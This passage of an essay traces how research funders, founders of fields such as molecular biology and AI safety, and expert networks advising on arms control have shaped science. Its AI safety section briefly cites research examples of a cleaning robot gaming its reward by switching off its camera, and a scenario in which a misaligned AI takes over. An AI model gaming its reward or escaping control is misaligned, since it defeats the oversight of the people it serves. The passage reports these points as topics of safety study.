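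American worries about the Japanese plan helped DARPA win money for its Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. DARPA promised a vehicle that could drive itself cross-country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. These projects needed progress in several areas at once, including computer vision, speech recognition and hardware speed, and some of it came too late. In the late 1980s new managers cut back much of the AI work. The programme advanced parallel computing but did not produce the machine intelligence that DARPA had promised.

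DARPA, Licklider's old agency, also ran Strategic Computing, so its freedom to choose projects cannot by itself explain his success. Licklider divided his funding among groups with their own ideas, while Fuchi committed his project to one style of programming and Strategic Computing tied its research to a public timetable. Timing may matter just as much, since 1960s hardware could support interactive computing, but 1980s hardware was far too slow for what DARPA wanted from computer vision. These few famous programmes are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

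### What happened when managers overruled the reviewers

ARPA-E provides better evidence because it collects outside reviews but lets its managers ignore them. This allowed Goldstein and Kearney to compare the managers' choices with the ones the scores would have produced, using 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, most of which had two to four reviews. If a programme funded nine proposals, they assumed that peer review would have funded the nine with the highest average scores. They called a funded proposal "promoted" if it fell outside that group.

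By this measure, managers had promoted 55% of the 165 projects that finished by the end of 2015, which together received $393 million. If their choices had been unrelated to the scores, the figure would have been about 69%, so managers and reviewers agreed to some extent. Managers seemed to look for proposals with at least one enthusiastic supporter. An extra point on a proposal's highest score was associated with a 16-percentage-point higher chance of funding, while an extra point on its lowest score made no clear difference. Managers also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative", though only 2% of reviews used the word.

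Goldstein and Kearney then counted papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. They ranked proposals by average, lowest and highest score, and for each ranking compared promoted projects with the rest on five measures. They found no significant difference in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Both exceptions came from the ranking by lowest score, where promoted projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the outputs, so the most critical reviewer may sometimes have noticed a real problem.

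These results are encouraging for managers, but the margins of error are wide. When proposals are ranked by average score, promoted projects could have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication to 9 points more likely. Every project in the comparison also had a manager's approval. A fairer test would compare the promoted projects with the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected, but nobody knows what those would have achieved. The study also covers only a few years, whereas ARPA-E hopes for rare successes that may take decades. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and Kearney invests with a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies.

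ARPA-E's record with young companies is mixed. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that the agency funded in 2010 with other young clean-energy companies. The ARPA-E firms filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar firms, even after the researchers allowed for earlier patents. They also did better commercially than applicants that ARPA-E had rejected. But they showed no clear advantage over clean-energy start-ups in general in raising venture capital, surviving, being acquired or going public, though a sample of 25 could easily be too small to show one.

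The extra patents are hard to interpret because managers may have chosen more inventive firms, helped firms to invent more, or only encouraged them to patent what they would have invented anyway. According to Physics Today, ARPA-E complained that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored.

Even if managers choose well at ARPA-E, their method may not suit other fields. In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and two researchers who also worked on the ARPA-E studies argue that the ARPA model works best when the funder has a practical mission, the technology is young enough to improve a great deal, and good ideas have trouble reaching investors or users without help. Better batteries for electric cars met these conditions in 2010. Basic research without a practical target doesn't meet them all, and neither does a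 mature technology that companies are already improving. The conditions are plausible, but they come from an argument about how innovation works, and nobody has tested them by assigning fields to different funding methods.

New agencies could provide such tests. Buck (2022), in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, urges them to vary their methods deliberately, since otherwise they may not know in ten years whether they made any difference. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. This would give committees some of the freedom that ARPA-E's managers use when they back a proposal that has one strong supporter.

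### When a few funders set the agenda

Fosdick's warning about the power to set trends matters most where scientists have few other sources of money. This can happen in a small field, such as AI safety, where a few philanthropists have paid for much of the research, or in a large field dominated by a state programme.

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) raises this concern about the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025. The programme is meant to connect the department's supercomputers and laboratories with AI agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. Its stated goal is to double scientific productivity within ten years. Jeannot, who works at the French computing institute Inria, argues that national security and industrial competition, especially with China, determine the programme's priorities and time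 horizons. He also fears that AI-driven science will reduce the variety of approaches researchers try.

His essay includes no measurements of this effect, and Licklider's office is a partial counterexample. The Pentagon funded the office to improve military command, but Licklider interpreted that aim so broadly that academics could pursue their own ideas. A programme like Genesis may give researchers less freedom because it supplies the equipment as well as the money. They could start choosing questions that suit the shared machines even if no official tells them to.

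The same department also uses a much less centralised method, its Laboratory Directed Research and Development scheme, which lets the national laboratories choose early-stage projects themselves. IFP's *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) argues that this encourages riskier research, and credits the scheme with early support for work that led to a Nobel Prize. One prize is weak evidence, since most large funders have supported work that led to one. A better argument for the scheme is that if one laboratory turns down a good idea, another can still fund it.

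## Founding a research field and guarding it

A research field needs people who will keep working on a question after a grant ends. *Field-building* means deliberately creating such a field by defining problems, recruiting and training researchers, setting up venues and securing money. The founders often become gatekeepers, and the habits that helped them start the field can then keep newcomers out.

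### Delbrück and the phage group

Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, came to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 on a fellowship from the Rockefeller Foundation, where Warren Weaver was bringing physicists into biology. Delbrück wanted to know how genes copy themselves and had a vague idea that viruses might be a simple place to look. At Caltech he met Emory Ellis, who worked on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Ellis grew a layer of bacteria on a plate, and wherever a single phage landed, its descendants left a clear spot visible to the naked eye. Researchers could study reproduction by counting these spots, which took very little equipment. Ellis recalled that Delbrück's first comment was "I don't believe it", according to the memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*.

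Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey soon took up the same problem. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages and one strain of bacteria, so that laboratories could compare their results. The next year he organised a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island. In *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, Johnston calls the course instrumental in shaping molecular biology. A physicist who took it could start experiments almost at once.

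Delbrück accepted a chair at Caltech at the end of 1946. The memoir describes Cold Spring Harbor as the group's "Mecca" and his Caltech laboratory as its "Vatican". Until 1953, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology. Some of the physicists had probably read *What Is Life?*, Erwin Schrödinger's popular 1944 book, which discussed Delbrück's ideas about the gene. Edgar and Wood point out in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life* that many of the next generation's leading molecular biologists were students or postdoctoral fellows in the Caltech group.

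The sociologist Nicholas Mullins used this case to build a general model of how new fields develop. The model, set out in *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972), starts with a "paradigm group" of two or more established scientists who have come to see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without having met. They become a "network" when they talk regularly in pairs and threes, recruit one another and take on students. A "cluster" forms when several researchers and their students gather at one or a few institutions, start to think of themselves as a group and acquire a name that outsiders recognise. If universities then offer regular training and posts in the subject, the cluster becomes a "specialty". Its members scatter, and many no longer know each other.

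Most groups never get that far. According to Harvey's account of the model in *Social Research Glossary* (2012), Mullins thought that a successful group needed a research programme, a place to train students, money, and an organiser as well as ideas. Delbrück was unusual in supplying both the organising and many of the ideas. Harvey objects that Mullins supported his general claims with only a few unsystematic examples and did not explain why only some groups get money.

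Delbrück's phage group clearly created phage genetics, but it was only one of several groups that created molecular biology. Oswald Avery's team in New York, which was not part of the phage group, published strong evidence in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. Watson was Luria's student, but he worked out DNA's structure in Cambridge with Francis Crick, using X-ray results from London. When Delbrück's colleagues published a volume of essays on the origins of molecular biology in 1966, the crystallographer John Kendrew complained that it neglected the British work on the structure of molecules.

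### Why some scientific movements succeed

In 2005 the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross published *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, which treats new fields as a kind of social movement. They define a movement as an organised attempt to change what a field studies or how it works, against the field's existing habits. A movement is political because its success would redistribute posts, money and attention.

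Frickel and Gross suggest that such a movement is more likely to begin when people of high standing are unhappy with their field. Its chances improve if members can get jobs and funding, have places to spend time with possible recruits, and describe their ideas in terms that matter to the people they want to persuade. The Cold Spring Harbor course was a good place to recruit. Delbrück could also present biology to physicists as a source of deep unsolved problems when some of them were tired of war work.

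In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), Frickel called it largely mistaken to think that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, ideas win when their supporters organise better than the opposition. He also admitted that the evidence is mostly case studies, which cannot show how often movements with the same advantages fail. Like the famous stories about the atomic bomb, the cases are mostly successes, so the theory is more useful as a list of things to look for than for predicting which field will succeed.

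### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth triumphs mainly because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for a milder form of this effect in American life science. They selected nearly 13,000 leading researchers based on their grants, citations, patents or honours, and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

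They then decided which papers belonged to each dead scientist's subject. For each paper from the scientist's laboratory in the five years before the death, they used PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, to find articles with similar wording and keywords. For example, Ira Herskowitz's laboratory published a paper in 1998 on how yeast forms spores, and PubMed listed 72 related articles. They treated each such set as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields. The method takes no account of who cites or works with whom, so it does not favour the dead scientist's friends.

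For comparison, the economists looked for papers from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, by leading scientists of about the same age who were still alive. One match for the yeast paper was a hepatitis C paper by Alan Perelson. Publication in the resulting 31,142 comparison subfields had followed the same trend up to the year of the death.

Most subfields shrink as they age, so simply comparing output before and after a leading scientist's death would be misleading. Suppose outsiders' papers fall from 10 a year to 9 in subfields where the leading scientist is still alive, and from 10 to 9.8 where the scientist has died. Output has fallen in both cases, but the death has left it about 9% higher than it would otherwise have been.

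After a scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the increase from everyone else outweighed the decrease from co-authors. Total output rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The growth came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. They published about 38% more papers in the subfield that ranked among the most cited 1%, while the number of papers with few citations did not clearly rise. Their overall output did not increase, so at least some of this work replaced papers they would have written in other subjects. This is stronger evidence that the deaths redirected research than that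 they increased it.

Few of the dead scientists had formal power to keep rivals out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders mostly stayed away because they did not want to compete with someone so eminent. Outsiders published about 13% more papers after the death of a scientist whose citations were above the group's average, but only 4% more after the death of a scientist with fewer citations.

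Some subfields stayed hard to enter even after a very eminent scientist died. The table compares subfields below and above the median on five features.

| Feature of the subfield | Change in outsiders' papers, below median | Change in outsiders' papers, above median |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related subject matter | +22% | +7% |
| Researchers who mostly work with each other | +14% | +7% |
| Former co-authors on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
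| Editorials by former co-authors, a sign of journal posts | +16% | +9% |
| Former co-authors' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

The differences in all five comparisons are in the same direction, but several are small enough to be due to chance. Subfields with powerful co-authors may also differ in other ways that discourage newcomers. The evidence for the main result is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why entry stayed blocked in some subfields.

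An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), suggests that a star's death does more harm. It followed the co-authors of 112 leading academics who had died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. This drop is smaller than the 20.7% in the later study because it covers all of a co-author's work, whereas the later figure covers only work in the dead scientist's subfield and so also reflects co-authors moving to other topics.

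The two studies are compatible, because an eminent scientist can both supply ideas that colleagues cannot replace and lead outsiders to work on something else. Guarding a field can also help it. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that a young field may progress faster if its members share assumptions and methods, and Delbrück's agreement on seven phages is a good example. In an old field, the same agreement could stop researchers from noticing that they have chosen the wrong organism.

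Scientists who change fields may bring new ideas partly because they are less attached to old ones. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) examined about 87,000 scientists with careers of at least forty years. Late in their careers, those who had kept changing fields were about as likely to write papers that displaced earlier work as narrow specialists were early in theirs. This is only a correlation, and unusually original people may also be more willing to change fields.

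Eminent figures probably have less power where a result can settle an argument quickly. In *The Crucial Calculation as a Motivating Force In Particle Physics* (2020), the physicist Howard Schnitzer recalls that from about 1955 to 1985, particle theorists often changed topics because of a single calculation, often by someone who was not a dominant figure. Theorists left one popular approach to nuclear forces after it became too complicated, an attempt to extend it failed and experiments contradicted a related theory. His account is one participant's memory, but it is a reason to be careful about applying results from medicine to every science.

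### The perceptrons dispute

Neural networks had no such decisive result in the 1960s. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced the perceptron, a simple network that learns to sort patterns. In its basic form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes.

Such a network cannot learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t cannot be negative. With one input on, the answer must be "yes", so a and b must each be greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the network also answers "yes" when both inputs are on. An extra layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem,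 but researchers at the time had no good general method for training one.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved more general limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), and suggested that adding layers would probably not help much. In the usual story, the book ended most work on neural networks until the 1980s.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran reconstructed the dispute partly from interviews with participants. His *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993) treats the three main American groups separately because they gave up neural network research in different ways. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had trouble training networks with several layers and turned to electronic signal filters. The group at the Stanford Research Institute moved towards robots that relied on symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. Rosenblatt's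 interests shifted to experiments on memory in rats, and he died in 1971. Much of this happened before Minsky and Papert's book appeared, though they had been making their case in talks and drafts for several years.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that *Perceptrons* came to look like a refutation because symbolic AI had already won. Supporters of symbolic AI had the university posts and most of the military money, including the large grants that J. C. R. Licklider's office had made to MIT. The claim that mathematics had settled the question made this outcome look inevitable. Specialists knew that the proofs covered only certain networks and disagreed about what followed for the rest. An essay by Triple Ampersand (2020) discusses this difference between the "official" history and how researchers in the area understood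 the dispute.

Papert later conceded much of the point, writing that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this" (Papert, 1988). He told the story as a version of Snow White, reprinted in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, in which symbolic AI sends Minsky and Papert to kill her sister so that she can keep the Pentagon's research money. Papert is a fairly credible witness on what the book proved, because he was playing down his own work, but a fairy tale written almost twenty years later is poor evidence of what anyone intended in the 1960s.

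Another possible explanation is the cost of hardware. A reader commenting on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that large networks would have needed more silicon than researchers could afford at the time. This is plausible, and the lack of a widely known training method would have been a serious obstacle even with cheaper machines.

The book therefore does little to explain why the main groups left. It probably explains more about why so few people came back in the 1970s, since a student or funding officer who doubted neural networks could now cite a theorem. Even without the book, the field would have stayed small until 1986, when researchers popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers. Neural networks later went out of fashion again, and CIFAR supported Geoffrey Hinton's group during that period.

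### How AI safety became a field

The idea that intelligent machines might escape human control is much older than the field of AI safety. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published a warning in 1960, and the mathematician I. J. Good published another in 1965. Both were highly respected, but they did not train students to work on the problem, and there were no powerful AI systems to study.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. From 2009 the web forum LessWrong gave scattered people a place to argue and find collaborators. They had what Mullins calls a network, but most machine-learning researchers ignored it. While running MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel about scientific movements and asked who might put such research to practical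 use. The next year he joined Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 drew several well-known AI researchers into AI safety. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants. But young machine-learning researchers still needed safety problems that their colleagues would accept as normal science.

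*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, helped to give the field a list of research problems. It described accidents that might happen with ordinary learning systems. For instance, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or switch off its camera because it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess. Researchers could work on these problems without holding any particular view on superintelligence. A longer list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, followed in 2021.

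This is a good example of what Frickel and Gross mean by describing an idea in terms that matter to the people one wants to persuade. The list was only part of the reason for the change. Researchers were already studying why small changes to an image could fool a neural network, and the list gave such work a common name and connected it to the older worry about control.

Most of the early money came from a few donors. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid for a new centre under Stuart Russell at Berkeley in 2016 and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, was another important donor. The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, quickly added a large amount in 2022, then collapsed with his company that November.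 Donors also paid for doctoral fellowships and for training programmes such as MATS, which began in 2021 and pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. MATS plays a role similar to that of Delbrück's summer course.

The field started small and has grown fast. Stephen McAleese estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risks from AI had about 400 staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The figures are rough because many employees of AI companies do some safety work, and it is hard to decide whom to count. MATS announced places for 120 people in its summer 2026 programme.

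Some of this growth would have happened without the founders. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies had commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The founders probably made the most difference before then, when few other people would have paid for the work. By the time companies and governments wanted specialists, a few already existed.

### Whether AI safety keeps other people out

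Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors (2024) describe AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. They examine the community's online forums and career advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its safety research and its prize competitions. They trace many of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money.

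In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, get career advice from the same movement, join an AI company and then read safety papers on the movement's forums. Members take the movement's assumptions with them into companies, universities, policy organisations and, as critics have noted, government offices in Washington.

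This pattern is real, but much of it would also fit the phage group, whose students learned a shared way of working at Caltech and took it to other universities. Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to study neighbouring communities in depth, so their evidence cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

Interviews within the field show more disagreement. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. They also disagreed about whether the first human-level AI would resemble current language models. Common answers about the field's mistakes included insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument. McLean warns that the sample is not representative. Everyone in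 it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews therefore show disagreement among people who share a basic concern, but give little evidence of how the field treats those who reject it.

Critics also argue that AI safety has crowded out other concerns about AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, has argued that wealthy donors promote speculative dangers while AI systems already harm people through discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. The concern is reasonable because attention and research posts are limited.

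One reply is that concern about one danger need not reduce concern about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments are good evidence about short-term public opinion, but they don't show what happens in a ministry with five staff or a conference with room for ten talks, where one subject can displace another.

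Defenders also argue that the donors' money would not otherwise have gone to research on discrimination. That is probably true of much of Open Philanthropy's spending, since its founders were comparing AI with causes such as pandemics and global health. The argument is weaker for government attention and for students, who might well have chosen a different problem in AI if the fellowships had funded work on it.

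AI safety shares several features that accompanied blocked entry in the life sciences, including close personal ties and a few dominant funders. Yet its founders did not keep control of its direction. MIRI's early mathematical work on idealised agents lost ground to experiments on language models, mostly by people with a background in machine learning, and in 2024 MIRI shifted towards policy and public communication. The newcomers were able to enter while the founders were still alive, partly because language models gave them something to test. They still depended heavily on the same few donors and companies for money, so a researcher who doubts those funders' shared assumptions may find it much harder to get started.

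## Advising governments

Researchers who start a field can choose their own questions, but they need ministers and officials to act on the answers. The political scientist Peter Haas used the idea of an epistemic community to explain how experts can change what several governments want at once. Ahmed and her co-authors later applied the idea to AI safety.

### Why governments turn to expert networks

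In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on epistemic communities, Haas (1992) lists four things that members of such a community share: values that give them a reason to act, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Marine ecologists, for instance, might agree that coastal waters are worth protecting, that sewage feeds algae which use up the oxygen, that everyone should measure this effect in the same way, and that cities should treat their sewage. This combination distinguishes an epistemic community from a profession, which may share standards of evidence without wanting any particular policy, and from a lobby, which may want a policy without caring how anyone tests its claims.

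Governments turn to small groups of experts when they are uncertain. A minister can guess at a rival's intentions on her own, but she needs scientists to work out how a refrigerant gas will affect the ozone layer. She may not even know what is in her country's interest. Leaders are slow to change their habits, though, and Haas notes that they often ask for help only after a crisis. Some of his contributors expected leaders to defer to whoever had credible technical knowledge, while others expected them to take advice only when it served their existing aims.

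Experts gain more lasting influence when they take government posts. Governments in 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982, and these agencies needed specialists. Specialists in government posts can draft the minister's papers, and they may stay after the minister leaves. They can also represent their country at negotiations, where the other countries' officials may have trained in the same subject.

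Haas acknowledges several limits to this theory. Earlier studies of American science policy found that scientists had only slight and temporary influence. When experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the matter. *Rethinking Epistemic Communities* (Cross 2013) adds that these communities vary in strength, and that researchers need to study how they work internally to explain why.

### The Mediterranean clean-up

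By the early 1970s, many people feared that sewage, oil and industrial waste were killing the Mediterranean. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) brought the coastal states together in Barcelona in February 1975, and sixteen of them adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan. A treaty followed a year later.

Some governments cared mainly about oil from tankers, while several poorer countries suspected that pollution controls would slow their industries. Algeria's president, Houari Boumédiène, had said that he opposed a better environment if it meant less bread for Algerians.

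UNEP paid for research and gave instruments and training to marine laboratories around the Mediterranean. The laboratories' work helped establish that much of the pollution came from the land, through rivers, drains and factory pipes. This was awkward for governments, because treating a city's sewage costs far more than banning tankers from washing out their tanks at sea. They nevertheless signed a protocol on pollution from land in 1980.

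In *Do Regimes Matter?*, Haas (1989) argues that the Mediterranean Action Plan gave power to a group of experts, who then pushed their governments towards new aims. In Algeria and Egypt, scientists connected with the plan gained positions in or close to government, and both countries, at first suspicious of the plan, came to support it. He found that governments generally did less where such experts held few posts.

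The comparison supports the claim that giving ecologists government posts helped, but it doesn't show how much. A government that already wants cleaner water will hire more ecologists, so the posts could be a result of the policy. Algeria is evidence against this, since its government was hostile before the experts arrived. But UNEP also offered equipment and money, which could have reduced a poor country's opposition whoever held the posts. The comparison also covers fewer than twenty countries, which differed in wealth, tourism and industry as well as in their use of experts.

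The plan's origin also doesn't explain everything that happened to it later. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes*, examine separately whether the theory explains how the plan operated. Governments' support for the rules doesn't show how clean the sea became either, because a government can sign a protocol and appoint an ecologist but still leave its sewage untreated.

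In negotiations over the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy ozone, the United States pressed for deep cuts and Britain resisted them. Scientists and officials who favoured strict limits were well placed in the US Environmental Protection Agency and State Department, while the British government listened more to its chemical industry. But the United States had already banned most aerosol uses of these chemicals in 1978, and its largest producer, DuPont, had reason to prefer worldwide limits to limits that applied only in the United States, so it is hard to separate the influence of experts on the US position from that of commercial interests.

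### How arms control reached Moscow

Nuclear strategy left even more room for theory, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community played a key part in creating the shared understanding on which nuclear arms control rests. Its members were scientists and strategists at universities such as Harvard and MIT and at RAND, a think tank funded largely by the US Air Force. In the late 1950s they began to argue that the two superpowers could make war less likely without disarming, if neither could gain by striking first.

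One surprising consequence was that missile defences could be dangerous. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds interceptors that can destroy 90. If its rival launches everything, 910 missiles get through. But if the country with interceptors strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, its rival can fire back only 100, and only 10 get through. The interceptors are much more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that is attacked first. The rival therefore has reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis.

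Several of these people joined the Kennedy administration in 1961, including Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who became the president's science adviser. Leo Szilard never held such a post, but Adler credits him with considerable indirect influence. Szilard was among the first to oppose missile defences, and people who did have access to officials took up his ideas.

The argument that missile defences could speed up the arms race reached Soviet scientists partly through the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings that began in 1957. The American electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented it at a meeting in India in 1964, but most of their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced. As late as June 1967, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin told American leaders that defensive weapons were not the problem. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile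 (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two defensive sites.

Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that scientists and other activists who worked across borders helped change Soviet policy, contrary to observers who thought their influence negligible. According to a *Physics Today* review of the book, officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. But some of the Soviet participants were senior members of the Academy of Sciences and could speak to people near the top.

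The rival explanation is that Soviet leaders could have wanted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without being persuaded by scientists' arguments about strategic stability. The Soviet defences around Moscow were expensive and not very good, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved a new American system. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that they would lose a race in defensive technology. Both countries were also learning to put several warheads on one missile, a fairly cheap way to overwhelm any defence.

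The Soviet position changed after years of discussion with American scientists, but also after the United States decided to build its own defences, so the timing does not settle the dispute. The participants' testimony is also weak evidence. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, credited its proposals with the ABM Treaty and five other agreements, but ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, points out that he was trying to justify continued government support.

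*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the discussions, if they had any effect, led Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits. But its author doubts that the treaty depended on the discussions, since bargaining might have led to the same result. That seems right. The experts probably affected how soon the Soviet Union wanted a treaty and how much it was willing to limit, while the military balance gave both governments a reason to sign one.

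Personal ties between scientists could not keep governments working together when their aims changed. The United States and Russia began several joint programmes on nuclear security in the 1990s, and *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* traces how a scientific network helped support them. Many of the programmes later faltered, and most accounts attribute this to high-level politics and changing national interests.

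### The Franck Report and the campaign of 1946

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had far less success in deciding how it was used. By 1945 the laboratory in Chicago had solved most of its wartime problems, and its staff had time to think about what would come next. A committee led by the physicist James Franck, which included Szilard, finished a report on 11 June.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy could preserve the United States' monopoly on the atomic bomb for only a few years, because other countries knew the basic physics. After that, only international control could prevent an arms race, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such control required. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of other countries. According to CERN Courier, the scientists had also discussed forgoing even a test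 explosion.

Franck took the report to Washington but did not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and left it with his staff. The committee advising Stimson had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. It then asked four leading physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, whether a demonstration could work. On 16 June they replied that they could think of none likely to end the war. Szilard gathered about seventy signatures on a petition to President Truman in July, but it moved slowly through Army channels and Truman probably never saw it.

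Szilard had helped to start the American programme, yet he had very little say over how it ended. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* explains that he and other pioneers lost influence once they came under Army command, and that General Groves considered the scientists "crackpots". *Organizational Dynamics of Atomic Scientists* adds that American science had little to do with government before the war, so scientists had few formal channels for pressing a political view.

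The experts had also given mixed advice. In January 1944 Szilard himself had written to Vannevar Bush that it would be hard to get political action on international control unless the bomb had been used in the war. The Franck committee's prediction that using it would make control harder was plausible, but it concerned diplomacy, on which physicists had no special authority. Nobody knows whether a demonstration would have persuaded Japan to surrender.

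In the autumn of 1945, some of the same people began campaigning against the May–Johnson bill, and the following year they succeeded. The bill, which the War Department backed, would have created an atomic energy commission on which serving officers could sit, and allowed long prison terms for breaches of security. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations, sent members to Washington and spent months explaining nuclear physics to politicians and reporters. They were no longer bound by wartime discipline, and after Hiroshima many people wanted to hear from them.

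The scientists campaigning against the War Department's May–Johnson bill had help from politicians and officials. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who wanted to lead on the subject, introduced a rival bill. Truman's budget officials disliked May–Johnson because it gave the president too little control over the commission, and Truman withdrew his support. He signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. The campaign succeeded even though the best-known experts opposed it or wavered. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton had at first endorsed May–Johnson.

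The May–Johnson bill might well have passed quickly without the scientists, since its sponsors had planned only brief hearings. That makes this one of the better cases for thinking that experts changed an outcome. Their victory was limited, however. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had civilian heads, but Congress added a military liaison committee and strict secrecy rules, and the commission went on to build thousands of bombs. The scientists' larger aim was international control, and talks on it at the United Nations had reached deadlock by the end of the year. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government* describes their influence at the highest levels as brief.

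### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The law required the AEC to have a General Advisory Committee, which gave the committee a formal standing that the Franck committee had lacked. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Fermi, Conant and the physicist Isidor Rabi. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to begin a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb.

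The eight members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee who met in October 1949 all advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Nobody had a design that clearly worked, and the effort would divert reactors from making plutonium. They also thought ordinary atomic bombs could already destroy almost any military target. Six of them warned that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called it evil in any light and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one.

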